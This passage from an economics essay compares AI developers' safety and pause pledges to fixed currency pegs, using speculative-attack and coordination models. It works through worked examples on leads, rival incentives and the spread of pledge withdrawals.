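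The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume they are truthful. Like Wang and colleagues, it also struggles to tell poor practices from poor disclosure. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights and leave customers to add the safety controls they need. The grades therefore call for caution, but the finding on pause pledges depends less on the panel's views, because anyone can compare the old and new wording.

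### How far the record can go

When a company withdraws a pledge before it falls due, the pledge never faces a hard test that it could pass or fail, although the withdrawal itself is informative. Economists would have the same difficulty judging currency pegs if governments could quietly abolish them a week before each crisis. The pledges to pause were the most likely to produce hard tests, and four leading developers have now loosened theirs.

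Some developers offer a conditional promise in their place, which will be tested even less often. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all said they would support slowing or pausing development, but only if companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on terms that each could verify. Until that happens, an opportunist could endorse the idea as easily as anyone else, so q is close to 1.

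The hard tests that developers have passed are also open to interpretation. Suppose an observer starts with a 0.3 probability that OpenAI is not opportunistic. If they think 50% of opportunistic companies would have paused work on Astra, they should raise that probability to 0.46. If they think 80% would have paused, if only to avoid a hacking scandal, they should raise it only to 0.35. The evidence is the same in both cases, and only the guess about how opportunistic companies would have behaved differs.

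Even if everyone agreed on which tests were hard, two successes would be too few to distinguish a very reliable developer from a fairly reliable one. A company that would break one hard pledge in ten has an 81% chance of keeping two in a row, and its chance of an unbroken run falls below 5% only at 29 pledges. A record of that length is a long way off, because under most capability thresholds no developer has yet had to hold back a finished model while a rival sold a comparable one.

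The next dated promise is to appoint outside auditors under the White House Accord by the end of December. A large company can do that at little cost, so meeting the deadline should hardly raise anyone's confidence, but missing it would be a bad sign.

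## Attacks that exhaust a limited reserve

A government that has kept every promise so far can still run out of the means to keep the next one. *A Model of Balance-of-Payments Crises* (Krugman, 1979) describes how this usually happens. A central bank defending a peg loses reserves gradually. Then, generally well before the gradual loss would have exhausted them, traders suddenly buy all the remaining reserves and the peg ends. The timing is odd because traders can see reserves falling, yet they neither attack at once nor wait until the reserves run out.

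Robert Flood and Peter Garber published a simpler version of the model in 1984. *Economic Models of Speculative Attacks and the Drachma Crisis of May 1994* (Flood and Kramer, 1996) sets it out step by step.

### Working out the date of the attack

Suppose the government of the invented country spends more than it raises in taxes, and its central bank covers the gap by creating crowns and lending them to the government. Economists call the central bank's lending at home domestic credit. The model needs these symbols, with money in billions of crowns and time in months:

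- S is the exchange rate, here the number of crowns that buy $100. K is the pegged value of S.
- M is the number of crowns people hold.
- D is domestic credit. It starts at D0 and grows by μ a month.
- R is the central bank's reserves, counted in crowns at the pegged rate. They start at R0.
- β is how many crowns people want to hold for each unit of S. When dollars cost more, prices are higher and people need more crowns to pay them.
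- α is how strongly people avoid crowns that are losing value.
- dS/dt is the monthly change in S.

The demand for crowns is then

M = βS − α(dS/dt)

Every crown in circulation comes from the central bank's lending or from its purchases of dollars, so M = R + D.

While the peg holds, S stays at K and dS/dt is zero, so people want to hold a constant βK crowns. The central bank keeps adding μ crowns a month anyway. People exchange the crowns they don't want for dollars, and after t months reserves have fallen to

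R = R0 − μt

Now suppose that traders bought all the remaining reserves and the central bank let the crown float. The shadow exchange rate, F, is the value S would take if the peg ended now in this way. With no reserves left, M would equal D. Credit would still grow by μ a month, so the price of dollars would rise by μ/β a month. Putting that into the demand equation gives

F = D/β + αμ/β²

The attack comes in the month T when F reaches K. At the start βK = R0 + D0, and by month T credit has grown to D0 + μT. Therefore

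D0 + μT + αμ/β = R0 + D0

T = R0/μ − α/β

The first term is the month in which reserves would run out without an attack. The second is how many months earlier the attack comes.

If R0 is 24, D0 is 76, μ is 2, α is 4 and β is 1, the peg is 100 crowns for $100 and T = 12 − 4 = 8.

| Month | Domestic credit | Reserves if nobody attacks | Shadow exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | 24 | 84 |
| 4 | 84 | 16 | 92 |
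| 8 | 92 | 8 | 100 |
| 10 | 96 | 4 | 104 |
| 12 | 100 | 0 | 108 |

Traders who bought all the reserves in month 4 would lose 8 crowns on every $100, because they would pay 100 crowns for dollars that would then be worth only 92. In month 10, the same purchase would bring an instant profit of 4 crowns on every $100. Each trader would therefore try to buy just before the others, which would move the attack to month 9, then to the middle of month 8, and so on until the start of month 8, when buying would bring neither a loss nor an instant profit.

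The central bank still has 8 billion in reserves at that point and loses all of it at once. Once the crown floats, the price of $100 rises by two crowns each month. People respond by wanting to hold 4 × 2 = 8 billion fewer crowns, which they exchange for the last of the reserves. The exchange rate is still 100 just after the attack and rises from there without jumping.

A larger reserve delays the attack without making it smaller. With 30 billion instead of 24, the peg lasts until month 11 and the attack again takes 8 billion. If the reserve is 24 billion but credit grows by 3 billion a month instead of 2, the attack comes in month 4 and takes 12 billion, half the reserve.

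### Where real attacks differ

In the model, the 8 billion crowns that traders hand over disappear from circulation. Real central banks usually replace them to keep money from becoming scarce at home. Flood, Garber and Kramer (1995) called the model's assumption "grossly at odds with actual experience" in *Collapsing Exchange Rate Regimes*, a paper prompted by the fall of the Mexican peso in December 1994. If the central bank in the example replaced the crowns, people would still hold 100 billion after an attack, and the shadow exchange rate would be 108 from the first day. Traders would attack immediately, so no such peg could last a week. Flood and colleagues instead used a different kind of model, in which investors do not treat domestic and foreign bonds as interchangeable.

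The central bank in the model also never fights back, but Greece's did in May 1994. Greece was letting the drachma fall at a controlled rate, and its public debt had reached about 120% of annual output. Rumours spread that the country was about to lift its remaining controls on moving money abroad, and in the week of 9 May the Bank of Greece spent about $1 billion, a quarter of its liquid reserves. It then raised its overnight penalty rate to 185%. By the middle of June the drachma had more than regained its losses against the dollar. Flood and Kramer suggest that traders attacked because the end of the controls had made it cheap to do so, and that the attack failed because high interest rates suddenly made it expensive.

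So T is a poor forecast of the day a particular peg will break. The model is more useful for showing that people who can foresee the end of a promise have a reason to act before it comes.

### When pressure pushes a currency up

A central bank can also face demand that would push its currency above the peg. To hold the peg, it sells its own currency, which it can create without limit, and takes in foreign money. Its reserves grow, so it cannot run out of them. Krugman pointed out that it may still have to stop because the new money causes inflation at home.

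The Bretton Woods system, which tied the main currencies to the dollar and the dollar to gold after the Second World War, suffered both ordinary and reverse attacks. From 1961, eight central banks sold gold from a shared pool to keep its price at $35 an ounce. In an ordinary attack on this limited reserve, traders bought so much gold that the pool closed in March 1968. The pegs between currencies survived for a few more years. Goldstein and Neumeyer (2026) argue in *I Don't Want Your Dollars* that reverse attacks then brought them down. American credit was growing faster than German or Japanese credit, and the United States did not defend the pegs itself, so other central banks had to buy the unwanted dollars.

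The German central bank, the Bundesbank, bought about $2 billion in the first three months of 1971 and another billion in April. It bought a billion more on 3 and 4 May, and another in the first 40 minutes of trading on 5 May. Then it stopped, and the mark floated. Each billion equaled about half a percent of Germany's annual output.

In Goldstein and Neumeyer's model, a peg breaks when the central bank reaches a ceiling on the dollars it will hold, rather than when it runs out of dollars, as in Krugman's. To reverse the earlier example, suppose a central bank starts with no dollars, will hold at most 24 billion, and shrinks its domestic credit by 2 billion a month, so it takes in 2 billion dollars a month. By the same algebra, traders attack in month 8, when the bank holds 16 billion, and sell it the last 8 billion at once, breaking a peg that would never have broken without the ceiling.

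Officials set the ceiling themselves, and they described it as a decision. On 5 May Friedrich Wilhelm von Schelling told the Bundesbank's council that its purchases had gone "to the limit of what is bearable". The Swiss National Bank reached a similar limit in 2015.

Goldstein and Neumeyer chose the ceiling to make their model reproduce the date each peg broke, so those dates can't test the model. The sizes of the attacks are a better test. For Germany in May 1971, the model predicts a sudden inflow of about 3% of annual output, but official reserves rose by only 0.8% of output, or nearly 2% including dollars the Bundesbank had agreed to take later. The model also wrongly predicts that German prices would fall after the mark floated. But it explains why Italy, where credit grew faster than in the United States, saw runs against its own currency and none against the dollar.

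### What an AI developer could run out of

A developer that holds back a model to keep a safety pledge uses up a reserve, which could be any of at least three things.

Cash is the easiest reserve to count. A company with $12 billion that loses $1 billion a month while it waits can last a year. But a developer in good financial health may give up long before its cash runs out, because money does not stop customers from moving to a better model. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, September 2026) noted that Anthropic had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position is unlikely to break a pledge for lack of cash. Cash would matter more to a weaker developer that depends on investors, who might all leave at once if each expected the others to go.

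Unlike a limited reserve, public goodwill tends to grow when a developer keeps a costly promise. In his November essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. If such choices attract staff, as he believes, each used up some of the lead and added to the goodwill. A developer loses goodwill mainly by breaking its word, so that loss is one of the costs of exit.

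That leaves the lead over rivals, which does shrink while a developer waits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, applied the idea to countries. In September he proposed that companies slow their progress on model capabilities so that safety work could keep up. But he wrote that this pacing would be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian governments, chiefly China's. Berkowitz quotes him as saying that if they slowed by more than that, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead.

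The lead that American companies as a group have over Chinese ones limits how far the American companies can all slow down together, while a single company's lead over its nearest competitor, which may well be American, limits what that company can do alone.

Neither is easy to measure. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country is supposed to lead in, by how much and for how long. A developer could be well ahead at writing software and behind at something else. The Bundesbank's tolerance for dollars was about as hard to measure.

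### Spending a lead

Suppose a developer is eight months ahead, meaning that its rival will need eight months to reach the level it has reached today. Suppose too that both normally improve at the same speed. The developer can stop work completely or merely slow down:

| Developer's speed | Lead lost each month | How long the lead lasts | Total delay to its own progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 1 month | 8 months | 8 months |
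| Half speed | 0.5 months | 16 months | 8 months |
| Three-quarters speed | 0.25 months | 32 months | 8 months |

Whatever speed it chooses, it can delay its progress by a total of eight months before the rival catches up. This is the same limit as Amodei's.

Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, if companies spent it on safety research, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), an analysis for the research group Forethought, puts the American lead in AI research at only a few months, and Anthropic wrote in May that Chinese laboratories were "not far behind" on the intelligence of their models. A lead that short cannot cover a delay of a year or two. The rest of the time would have to come from an agreement with China, which Amodei also wants, or from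 lengthening the lead.

Amodei has asked for help with the second. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that his essay urged Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on the use of data centres abroad. In currency terms, he was asking for a larger reserve. The Chinese government's hostile reply suggests that this may make the agreement harder to reach.

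Parrack is more optimistic because he thinks computing power is a better measure than the research lead. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. He estimates that one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. On that estimate, the American laboratory could work at 53% of its full speed without losing ground. If it stopped for four months, it would lose four months of its lead and could regain them in about four and a half. The estimate is rough, and the advantage depends on export controls that China may get round. An American company whose closest rival is another American company with just as many chips would not have this advantage.

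Slowing down may also reduce a developer's lead by less than the table implies. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had set OpenAI back by weeks to months. If more careful work prevents accidents like these, a developer could slow down and lose little or none of its lead.

### Why rivals are in no hurry

A trader in the model wants to sell her crowns before the peg breaks, so she has to act before other traders exhaust the central bank's reserves. In the example, this race makes the peg break four months earlier than it otherwise would.

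A rival AI company, unlike a currency speculator, profits while the pledge lasts. Suppose it earns an extra $200 million a month for as long as a cautious developer keeps its model off the market. It gains $1.6 billion if the pledge lasts eight months and only $600 million if the pledge breaks after three. Improving its own models wears down the developer's lead, but it would do that anyway. It has no reason to want the pledge to fail sooner or to rush to act before other rivals. Without a race among attackers, the pledge could last until the whole lead was gone, like a peg that survived to month 12.

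The developer might still give up early, because it can look ahead too. Suppose it has a lead of eight months and its safeguards will take twelve. If it waits eight months and then releases the model without them, it loses its lead and still breaks its pledge. It would do better commercially to drop the pledge on the first day. If the safeguards will take six months, it can keep its word and still be two months ahead. The pledge is therefore most secure when the developer expects to finish the safeguards well before its lead runs out. Otherwise, it may drop the pledge before its lead has begun to shrink, without any rival prompting it. Half-finished safeguards complicate this a little, since they may also be worth some delay.

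### Can a lead vanish in a day?

Traders can take the last $8 billion in an afternoon only because the central bank has offered to sell dollars to anyone at a fixed price. A developer doesn't offer to sell its lead, so rivals have to do the research themselves, and no amount of spending lets them do eight months of it in a day. The AI case also has no equivalent of the shadow exchange rate, because there is no fixed price at which a rival could decide to buy the lead.

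Theft is the main exception. Parrack warns that China or another state could take much or all of the American lead "overnight" by stealing a model's weights or copying research secrets. It could also use distillation, training one model on the output of another. He adds that the leading laboratories are not on course to be secure against a determined state. Such a loss would be sudden, but it would be more like a burglary at the central bank than a speculative attack, because the thief wants the model and would take it whether or not a pledge was under strain. Holding a model back may even protect part of a developer's lead, since rivals cannot distill a model they cannot use.

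A lead can also seem to vanish when it was never as long as the developer thought. A company that believes it is eight months ahead suddenly learns otherwise when a competitor, after gradual progress, releases something just as good. The company might then abandon a pledge abruptly, much as a new finance minister might abandon a peg after seeing the true size of the reserves.

Apart from these cases, the reserve model predicts that competitive pressure will weaken safety pledges gradually. A developer that feels its lead shrinking can shorten a delay, narrow what a promise covers or add a condition about competitors, and keep the rest. A central bank has less room to do this, because lowering a peg by 5% plainly breaks it. Zhu's finding that three-quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them is consistent with gradual erosion, although developers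 also revise their frameworks for other reasons. Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 fits the model less well, because it came in a single revision and, as far as the public record shows, no long pause had used up the company's lead beforehand. It looks more as if the company looked ahead and did not expect to be able to keep its promise.

### Who gains when a pledge falls

The developer most obviously gains from breaking a safety pledge, because it can then start selling the model, and it decides when to do so. A currency trader has both the motive and the means to break a peg, but among the parties to a safety pledge, only the developer clearly has both.

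When a developer breaks a safety pledge by releasing a model early, its customers gain a better model, and its investors gain if sales rise. An investor who expects the pledge to fail could buy shares in advance and profit from the release, much as a currency trader profits from a devaluation. But buying shares makes it easier for the company to raise money and so to delay the release, whereas selling a currency drains the central bank's reserves. Investors could do more harm to the pledge once they own shares, by pressing for an early release.

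When a developer breaks its pledge to wait, its rivals stop making the extra sales they made while it held back. Rivals with pledges of their own may also gain, because the breach gives them an excuse to relax those pledges. If their pledges depend on what competitors do, as part of Anthropic's does, the terms may already allow it.

Some critics would gain an argument. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, was among those who objected that slowing down lets adversaries catch up. On the day Amodei's September essay appeared, he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

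Arithmetic partly supports his suspicion. If a developer with an eight-month lead slows to half speed alone, it loses half a month of that lead every month. If everyone slows to half speed, its rivals need sixteen months instead of eight to reach its current level. Karpf accepts for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine, but observes that the company calling for a slowdown is the one currently winning the race. Amodei himself says one advantage of coordinated pacing is that developers would not have to sacrifice their commercial position.

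Steps that a company takes alone are better evidence that it is willing to give up some of its lead. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to only one such step, admitting outside evaluators, which reduces any lead only slightly. In November, he wrote that the company had also voluntarily begun to follow the rest of the framework he wants made law, which includes limits on speed.

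## Attacks that succeed because others are expected to join

In the reserve model, government spending makes the peg's collapse inevitable, and traders determine only when it happens. But Britain's peg broke in 1992 even though the government was not creating money to fund its spending. *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features* (Obstfeld, 1995) explains how a peg that could have lasted for years may fall because each trader expects the others to sell.

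### Two traders and a central bank

In Obstfeld's example, a central bank holds 10 units of foreign money in reserve. Two traders each hold 6 units of local currency, which they can exchange for the bank's foreign money at a rate of one to one. Selling costs a trader 1 unit, whether or not the peg holds. If the traders exhaust the reserves, the government devalues, and foreign money becomes worth 50% more in local currency.

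A trader who sells alone takes 6 of the 10 in reserves. The peg holds, and she loses the 1 it cost her to sell. If both traders sell, they ask for 12, so the reserves run out and each gets 5. The peg then breaks, and the devaluation adds 2.5 to the value of each trader's 5, so each makes 1.5 after the cost of selling.

| | Trader B holds | Trader B sells |
|---|---|---|
| Trader A holds | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets 0, B loses 1 |
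| Trader A sells | A loses 1, B gets 0 | A gets 1.5, B gets 1.5 |

The game has two equilibria, one in which both traders hold and one in which both sell. In each, neither trader would do better by changing only her own choice. Trader A should sell if she thinks B is more than 40% likely to sell, and B reasons the same way about A. A rumour that raises both traders' estimates from 30% to 50% can therefore break the peg, even if the economy has not changed.

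The size of the reserves determines whether expectations matter at all:

| Reserves | Gain from selling alone | Gain to each if both sell | What happens to the peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −1 | −1 | It holds |
| 10 | −1 | 1.5 | It holds or falls, depending on what traders expect |
| 6 | 2 | 0.5 | It falls |

With reserves of 20, the traders cannot break the peg even if both sell. With reserves of 6, either can break it alone, so each profits from selling, whatever the other does.

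Chamley (2012) calls a fixed exchange rate an open invitation to a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, and a hunter who tries alone goes hungry. Angeletos (2013), in *Crises and Multiple Equilibria*, traces the peg's vulnerability partly to the government's lack of commitment. If traders were certain that the government would never devalue, they would gain nothing by attacking the currency together.

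### How doubt makes a peg more expensive

Governments seldom wait until their reserves are gone to abandon a peg. They weigh the harm of keeping it against the harm of leaving it, and Obstfeld's second point was that traders' doubts make keeping it more harmful. If traders expect a devaluation, they demand higher interest to hold the currency. Higher interest rates raise unemployment, which gives the government more reason to devalue. Obstfeld's earlier paper, *The Logic of Currency Crises*, concluded that this cycle can produce crises that happen only because people expect them.

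Danielsson (2013), in *Currency Crisis Models*, sets out a simple version, in which a government that keeps its peg suffers a loss of

(ψg + ηd)²

Here g is how far the currency is overvalued and d is the devaluation traders expect, both in per cent. ψ and η measure how much each hurts. The government gives up the peg if this loss exceeds Q, the political damage and lost credibility that a devaluation would bring.

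Suppose that ψ is 1, η is 0.5, Q is 144 and the currency is overvalued by 10%. If traders trust the peg, d is zero and the loss is 100, so the government keeps the peg. If they expect a 10% devaluation, the loss is 225, so the government devalues. Traders are right in both cases. With these values of ψ, η and Q, the government keeps the peg when the overvaluation is below 8% and devalues when it is above 12%, whatever traders expect. Between 8% and 12%, the outcome depends on their expectations.

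In September 1992, Britain was probably in that middle range or past it. It was in recession, with unemployment above 10%, and George Soros's fund had borrowed billions of pounds and exchanged them for marks.

The Bank of England's rise to 12% on the morning of 16 September added little to a trader's costs, and the planned rise to 15%, which never took effect, would also have added little. Borrowing £100 million for a week costs about £38,000 more at 12% than at 10%, and about £96,000 more at 15%, but if the pound then fell by 10% against the mark, marks bought with that money would be worth £111 million. To deter traders, the Bank would have needed rates like Sweden's, and Macmillan's textbook points out that investors knew the government was reluctant to impose them. The Italian lira followed the pound out of the European exchange-rate system. Macmillan's textbook estimates that Britain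 spent £4 billion on the defence, while Danielsson puts the eventual loss at £3.3 billion.

It is hard to say how far the attack was self-fulfilling. Danielsson notes that most attacks come after an economy has weakened, and that traders in 1992 first attacked the countries in the worst condition. But Morris and Shin (1998), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, observe that Europe's pegs had been "ripe" for attack for at least two years. A weak economy may explain why traders could break the pound's peg, but not why they did so that week.

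### What changes when traders know slightly different things

In Obstfeld's game, the timing of an attack depends on a shift in mood that the model cannot explain. Morris and Shin thought this came from the unrealistic assumption that all traders have exactly the same information about the economy and know what the others will do. They showed that if traders' private information differs slightly, there is only one equilibrium.

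*The Role of Large Players in Currency Crises* (Corsetti, Pesenti and Roubini, 2002) gives a simple version with many small traders. The strength of the peg, θ, is the share of traders who must sell to break it. Each trader who sells pays c, and receives 1 if the peg falls. If everyone knows θ and it lies between 0 and 1, the peg can either hold or fall, as in Obstfeld's game.

Now suppose that each trader has only her own estimate of θ, which is slightly wrong, and sells if it is below a cut-off, x\*. Let θ\* be the strength below which the peg falls. It can be found in three steps:

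1. When the true strength is θ\*, just enough traders sell to break the peg. A share θ\* of them must therefore have estimates below x\*, and the other 1 − θ\* have estimates above it.
2. A trader whose estimate is exactly x\* must be indifferent between selling and holding. If she thinks the peg will fall with probability P, she expects to gain P − c from selling, so P must equal c.
3. From her position, the peg falls if her estimate exceeds the true strength by at least x\* − θ\*. Errors that large are the ones that put 1 − θ\* of the traders above the cut-off in step 1. Since she knows nothing else about θ, P is also 1 − θ\*.

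Therefore c = 1 − θ\*, or

θ\* = 1 − c

If c is 0.4, a peg falls when θ, the share of traders needed to break it, is below 0.6 and survives when θ is higher. If the estimates are very accurate, nearly everyone sells when θ is 0.59 and nearly everyone holds when it is 0.61. A slight deterioration in the economy can therefore set off a full-scale attack without any unexplained change of mood.

Raising interest rates to defend a peg makes selling the currency more expensive, but it can also weaken the peg by damaging the economy. In the formula, raising c from 0.4 to 0.5 would save a peg with a strength of 0.55, but not if the damage reduced that strength to 0.45.

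Small differences in information matter so much because traders have to guess what others believe. Suppose a peg is sound if its true score is at least 50, and every trader's reading is accurate to within one point. A trader who reads 52 knows that the peg is sound, but another trader may have read 50 and be unable to rule out a true score of 49. A trader who reads 54 can be sure that all the others think the peg is sound, but not that each of them knows the others think so too. Morris and Shin suggest that news such as the political trouble in Mexico's Chiapas province in 1994 could cause a crisis even if no investor thought it was relevant to the economy, because each might worry about how the others would react.

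A single big trader makes a peg more fragile. Corsetti and colleagues find that if one very well-informed trader controls a share λ of the money, the threshold rises to λ + (1 − λ)(1 − c). If c is 0.6, the threshold is 0.4 when all traders are small and 0.55 when one controls a quarter of the money. Part of the increase comes from small traders selling more readily because they expect the big one to sell. The big trader has a reason to sell first and let others see it.

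### Why an announcement can help or hurt

Morris and Shin concluded that a government should speak publicly and clearly, so that each trader knows what the others have heard. They thought the Clinton administration's $40 billion rescue package for Mexico worked more because of its publicity than its size.

However, traders can also use public information to coordinate an attack. Suppose c is 0.6, so that any peg stronger than 0.4 is safe when traders have only private estimates of its strength. If a central bank then publishes that its peg has a strength of exactly 0.7, all traders know that they can break it if 70% of them sell, and each knows that the others know it. This makes an attack possible where there would have been none. Publishing the strength of a 0.3 peg, which would otherwise certainly have fallen, means it may survive if all traders expect the others not to sell.

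Galvão and Shalders (2019), in *Self-Fulfilling Crises and Central Bank Communication*, worked out what a central bank should disclose if it assumes that traders will always settle on the outcome that is worst for it. The bank should choose a threshold in advance and announce only whether the economy is above or below it. Traders who hear "above" must consider that the economy may be so strong that even a successful attack would be unprofitable. The bank should set the threshold as low as it can without making an attack worthwhile.

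This works only if the bank commits to the rule before it knows how strong the economy is. Otherwise, pessimistic traders may force it to reveal everything.

### When it pays to resist

A government whose currency is under attack also has to consider what happens after the attack. In September 1992, several European governments refused to devalue together against the mark, even though a joint move would have relieved the pressure on all of them. Tarashev cites the explanation that each country's credibility on inflation rested on its peg, and that giving up the peg would have done lasting damage. Mexico ran into this problem in 1994, when its central bank devalued the peso and then could not hold the new rate.

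In Tarashev's model, as in his later one with Zabai, a government that is more tempted to devalue also gains more from keeping its peg and joining a currency union. If speculators all have the same information, the immediate temptation grows faster than the gain, so this government gives in sooner than a more committed one. If their information differs even slightly, they find it harder to act together. Their attack then depends less on what kind of government they face, and the less committed government may hold out longer.

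### Two developers who watch each other

Traders in the currency game coordinate to break someone else's promise, whereas AI developers whose pledges depend on one another would have to coordinate to keep their own. These pledges can fail without a speculator, because each developer can cause the failure it fears by acting on its doubts about the other.

Suppose two developers have promised to hold back their next models until the safeguards are ready. The invented payoffs below are for developer A, and B's mirror them. Each payoff includes profit and whatever value the company places on avoiding a disaster.

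| What A does | B keeps its pledge | B breaks its pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its pledge | 4 | 0 |
| Breaks it, in a stag hunt | 3 | 2 |
| Breaks it, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |

In the stag hunt, A does best by matching B. If q is the probability that B will keep its pledge, A expects 4q from keeping its own and 2 + q from breaking it, so it will keep its pledge only if q is at least two-thirds. If both developers are that confident in each other, both keep their pledges and get 4 each, but if neither is, both break them and get 2 each.

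The prisoner's dilemma differs from the stag hunt only in that a developer that breaks its pledge alone gets 5 instead of 3. It therefore does better by breaking its pledge even if it is certain that the other developer will keep its own. Reassurance doesn't help here, so the companies need a penalty. A fine of 2 for breaking a pledge while the other side keeps its own would turn the game back into the stag hunt, where reassurance matters.

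Qi's race between two firms, described earlier, is closer to the prisoner's dilemma, since a firm that expects its rival to wait gains by releasing just before it. The stag hunt is more plausible if a company's leaders fear an accident as much as they say, or if customers and governments would punish a company that was alone in breaking its pledge. Outsiders can't observe these payoffs or learn much about them by asking the companies. In both games, company A gains when company B keeps its pledge, even if A intends to break its own, so A has a reason to sound reassuring either way.

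Morris and Shin's argument also suggests that developers in the stag hunt may break their pledges. A developer that is unsure how its rival sees the situation might put the chance of restraint at about a half, below the two-thirds it needs to keep its own pledge. The pledges would be more likely to hold if a developer lost less when it kept its pledge and its rival didn't. If its payoff in that case were 1.5 instead of 0, it would need only a one-third chance that its rival would hold back. Quick detection might raise the payoff this much, because a developer that learned of a breach within days could resume work before it had lost much ground.

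### Nine hours in September

The heads of three rival developers endorsed Amodei's call for slower development on the day he published it, Saturday, 12 September 2026. Berkowitz gives the times in US Eastern time. The essay appeared at 10 a.m. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but about an hour later he wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

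If these companies are in a stag hunt, statements like these could help them cooperate. By the evening, all four knew what the others had said, and each knew that the others knew it too. Morris and Shin wanted governments to create this kind of shared knowledge. The sequence also resembles Corsetti and colleagues' account of a large trader who moves first so that others will follow.

But a trader who watched Soros sell pounds could see that he had money at stake, whereas the four endorsers risked almost nothing. None of them named a speed or a date, so they had nothing definite to expect of each other. Altman did announce one apparent sacrifice, saying that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. But he said this in an interview the day before the essay came out, so he was not responding to the essay.

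The companies also had a reason to make public statements that did not depend on trusting one another. Congressional elections were 51 days away, legislators were demanding action on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced systems illegal. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set. Because all four companies faced this threat, they could make the same statement on the same day without any of them expecting the others to slow down.

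Late that night, David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down unprompted. He claimed that a refusal would prove the talk was a bid for favourable regulation or an election-season trick, but a refusal is weak evidence of this because it can occur in both of the games above. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma refuses because it would rather race, while a sincere developer in a stag hunt also refuses if it doubts that the others will join it.

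Slowing down alone would be much better evidence, because a developer that does so risks the worst payoff in the table. How much Anthropic's voluntary limits on speed prove depends on whether they are strict enough to delay a release.

Sacks had a better argument about China, where, as Berkowitz notes, nobody was changing their mind in a similar way. The four companies can fully reassure one another and still have reason to race if a developer that will never slow down is close behind.

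### Does doubt make a safety pledge harder to keep?

Doubt about a peg raises interest rates within minutes. People who doubt a safety pledge would respond more slowly, and not all of them would respond in a way that hurts the developer.

Staff departures could make the failure of a safety pledge self-fulfilling. Suppose a developer has a lead of eight months, and the safeguards it has promised need 60 person-months of work. A team of ten can finish them in six months, so the company can keep its word and stay ahead. If four of them leave because they expect the company to release the model without the safeguards, the other six need ten months. The lead then runs out before the safeguards are ready, which gives the company a strong reason to release the model without them, even though it would have kept the pledge if the four had trusted it and stayed.

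The example assumes that the company can't replace them quickly, which may be true of experienced safety researchers. The reported shortage of computing power on OpenAI's former alignment team shows that safety staff can have good reason for such doubts. But it doesn't show that the doubts caused the failure, since the shortage would have been damaging even without the doubts.

Investors' doubts about a pledge may instead help a company keep it, since investors who expect an early release may be more willing to fund the company while it waits. If investors ran on a company short of cash, they would be losing confidence in its finances. Confidence in the pledge might even make such a run more likely, because investors would expect to wait longer for revenue.

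Rival developers are the closest match to currency traders. A rival that expects a cautious developer to release its model early may bring forward its own launch or order more computing power in case it has to compete. These preparations reduce the cautious developer's lead and make its pledge harder to keep, just as traders' doubts make a peg harder to defend by raising interest rates. Doubt does real harm in a stag hunt, where a rival that trusted the pledge would hold back, but changes little in a prisoner's dilemma, where the rival would press ahead whatever it believed.

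Publication could therefore strengthen or weaken safety pledges, as it can pegs. Six companies have promised to appoint auditors, who could all report on the same day whether each company had kept its commitments. If every report were clean, each developer would have more reason to expect restraint from the others. If a detailed report showed that one company was close to abandoning its commitments, the others might abandon theirs first. By Galvão and Shalders' reasoning, it would be safer to publish a simple verdict under a rule fixed in advance than full details. But their central bank wants only to protect its peg, whereas the public also wants to know how dangerous the models are, which a simple verdict could conceal.

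### Whether one withdrawal leads to others

Currency crises in the 1990s often spread between countries, sometimes ones with few obvious links. A simple explanation is that traders treat a crisis in Thailand as a signal to attack the Malaysian ringgit. Keister (2006), in *Expectations and Contagion in Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, agrees with critics that this explanation is too permissive, because if only expectations matter, calm in Thailand could serve as the signal just as well.

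Keister's own explanation depends on traders' wealth. Traders who expect a crisis to spread have a reason to bet against both currencies. If the first falls, their profits let them mount a bigger attack on the second. Suppose c is 0.4 and the second central bank can withstand sales of up to 7 billion. If traders have 10 billion between them, it takes 70% of them to break the peg, above the threshold of 60%, so the peg is safe. If profits from the first crisis raise their wealth to 12 billion, it takes only 58%, and the peg falls.

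Morris and Shin thought that traders' wealth would hardly matter when traders had very accurate information. Heinemann later showed that it still matters in that case, and Keister's argument relies on this correction.

In this model, belief in contagion is self-fulfilling, because traders who did not expect a crisis to spread would not have bet on both currencies. The model also predicts that crises will spread more often after large devaluations than after small ones, and that weak economies will be more likely to have crises. Keister finds both predictions broadly consistent with the evidence.

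Safety pledges are linked more directly than this. A developer that abandons its pledge and releases a model takes customers from developers that are still waiting, and it can spend the revenue on its next model. In the stag hunt above, B's withdrawal cuts A's payoff for keeping its pledge from 4 to 0. A would then want to withdraw too, even if it had never thought about contagion. The effect is presumably strongest when a large developer leaves first. If A expects B to withdraw, it may withdraw first.

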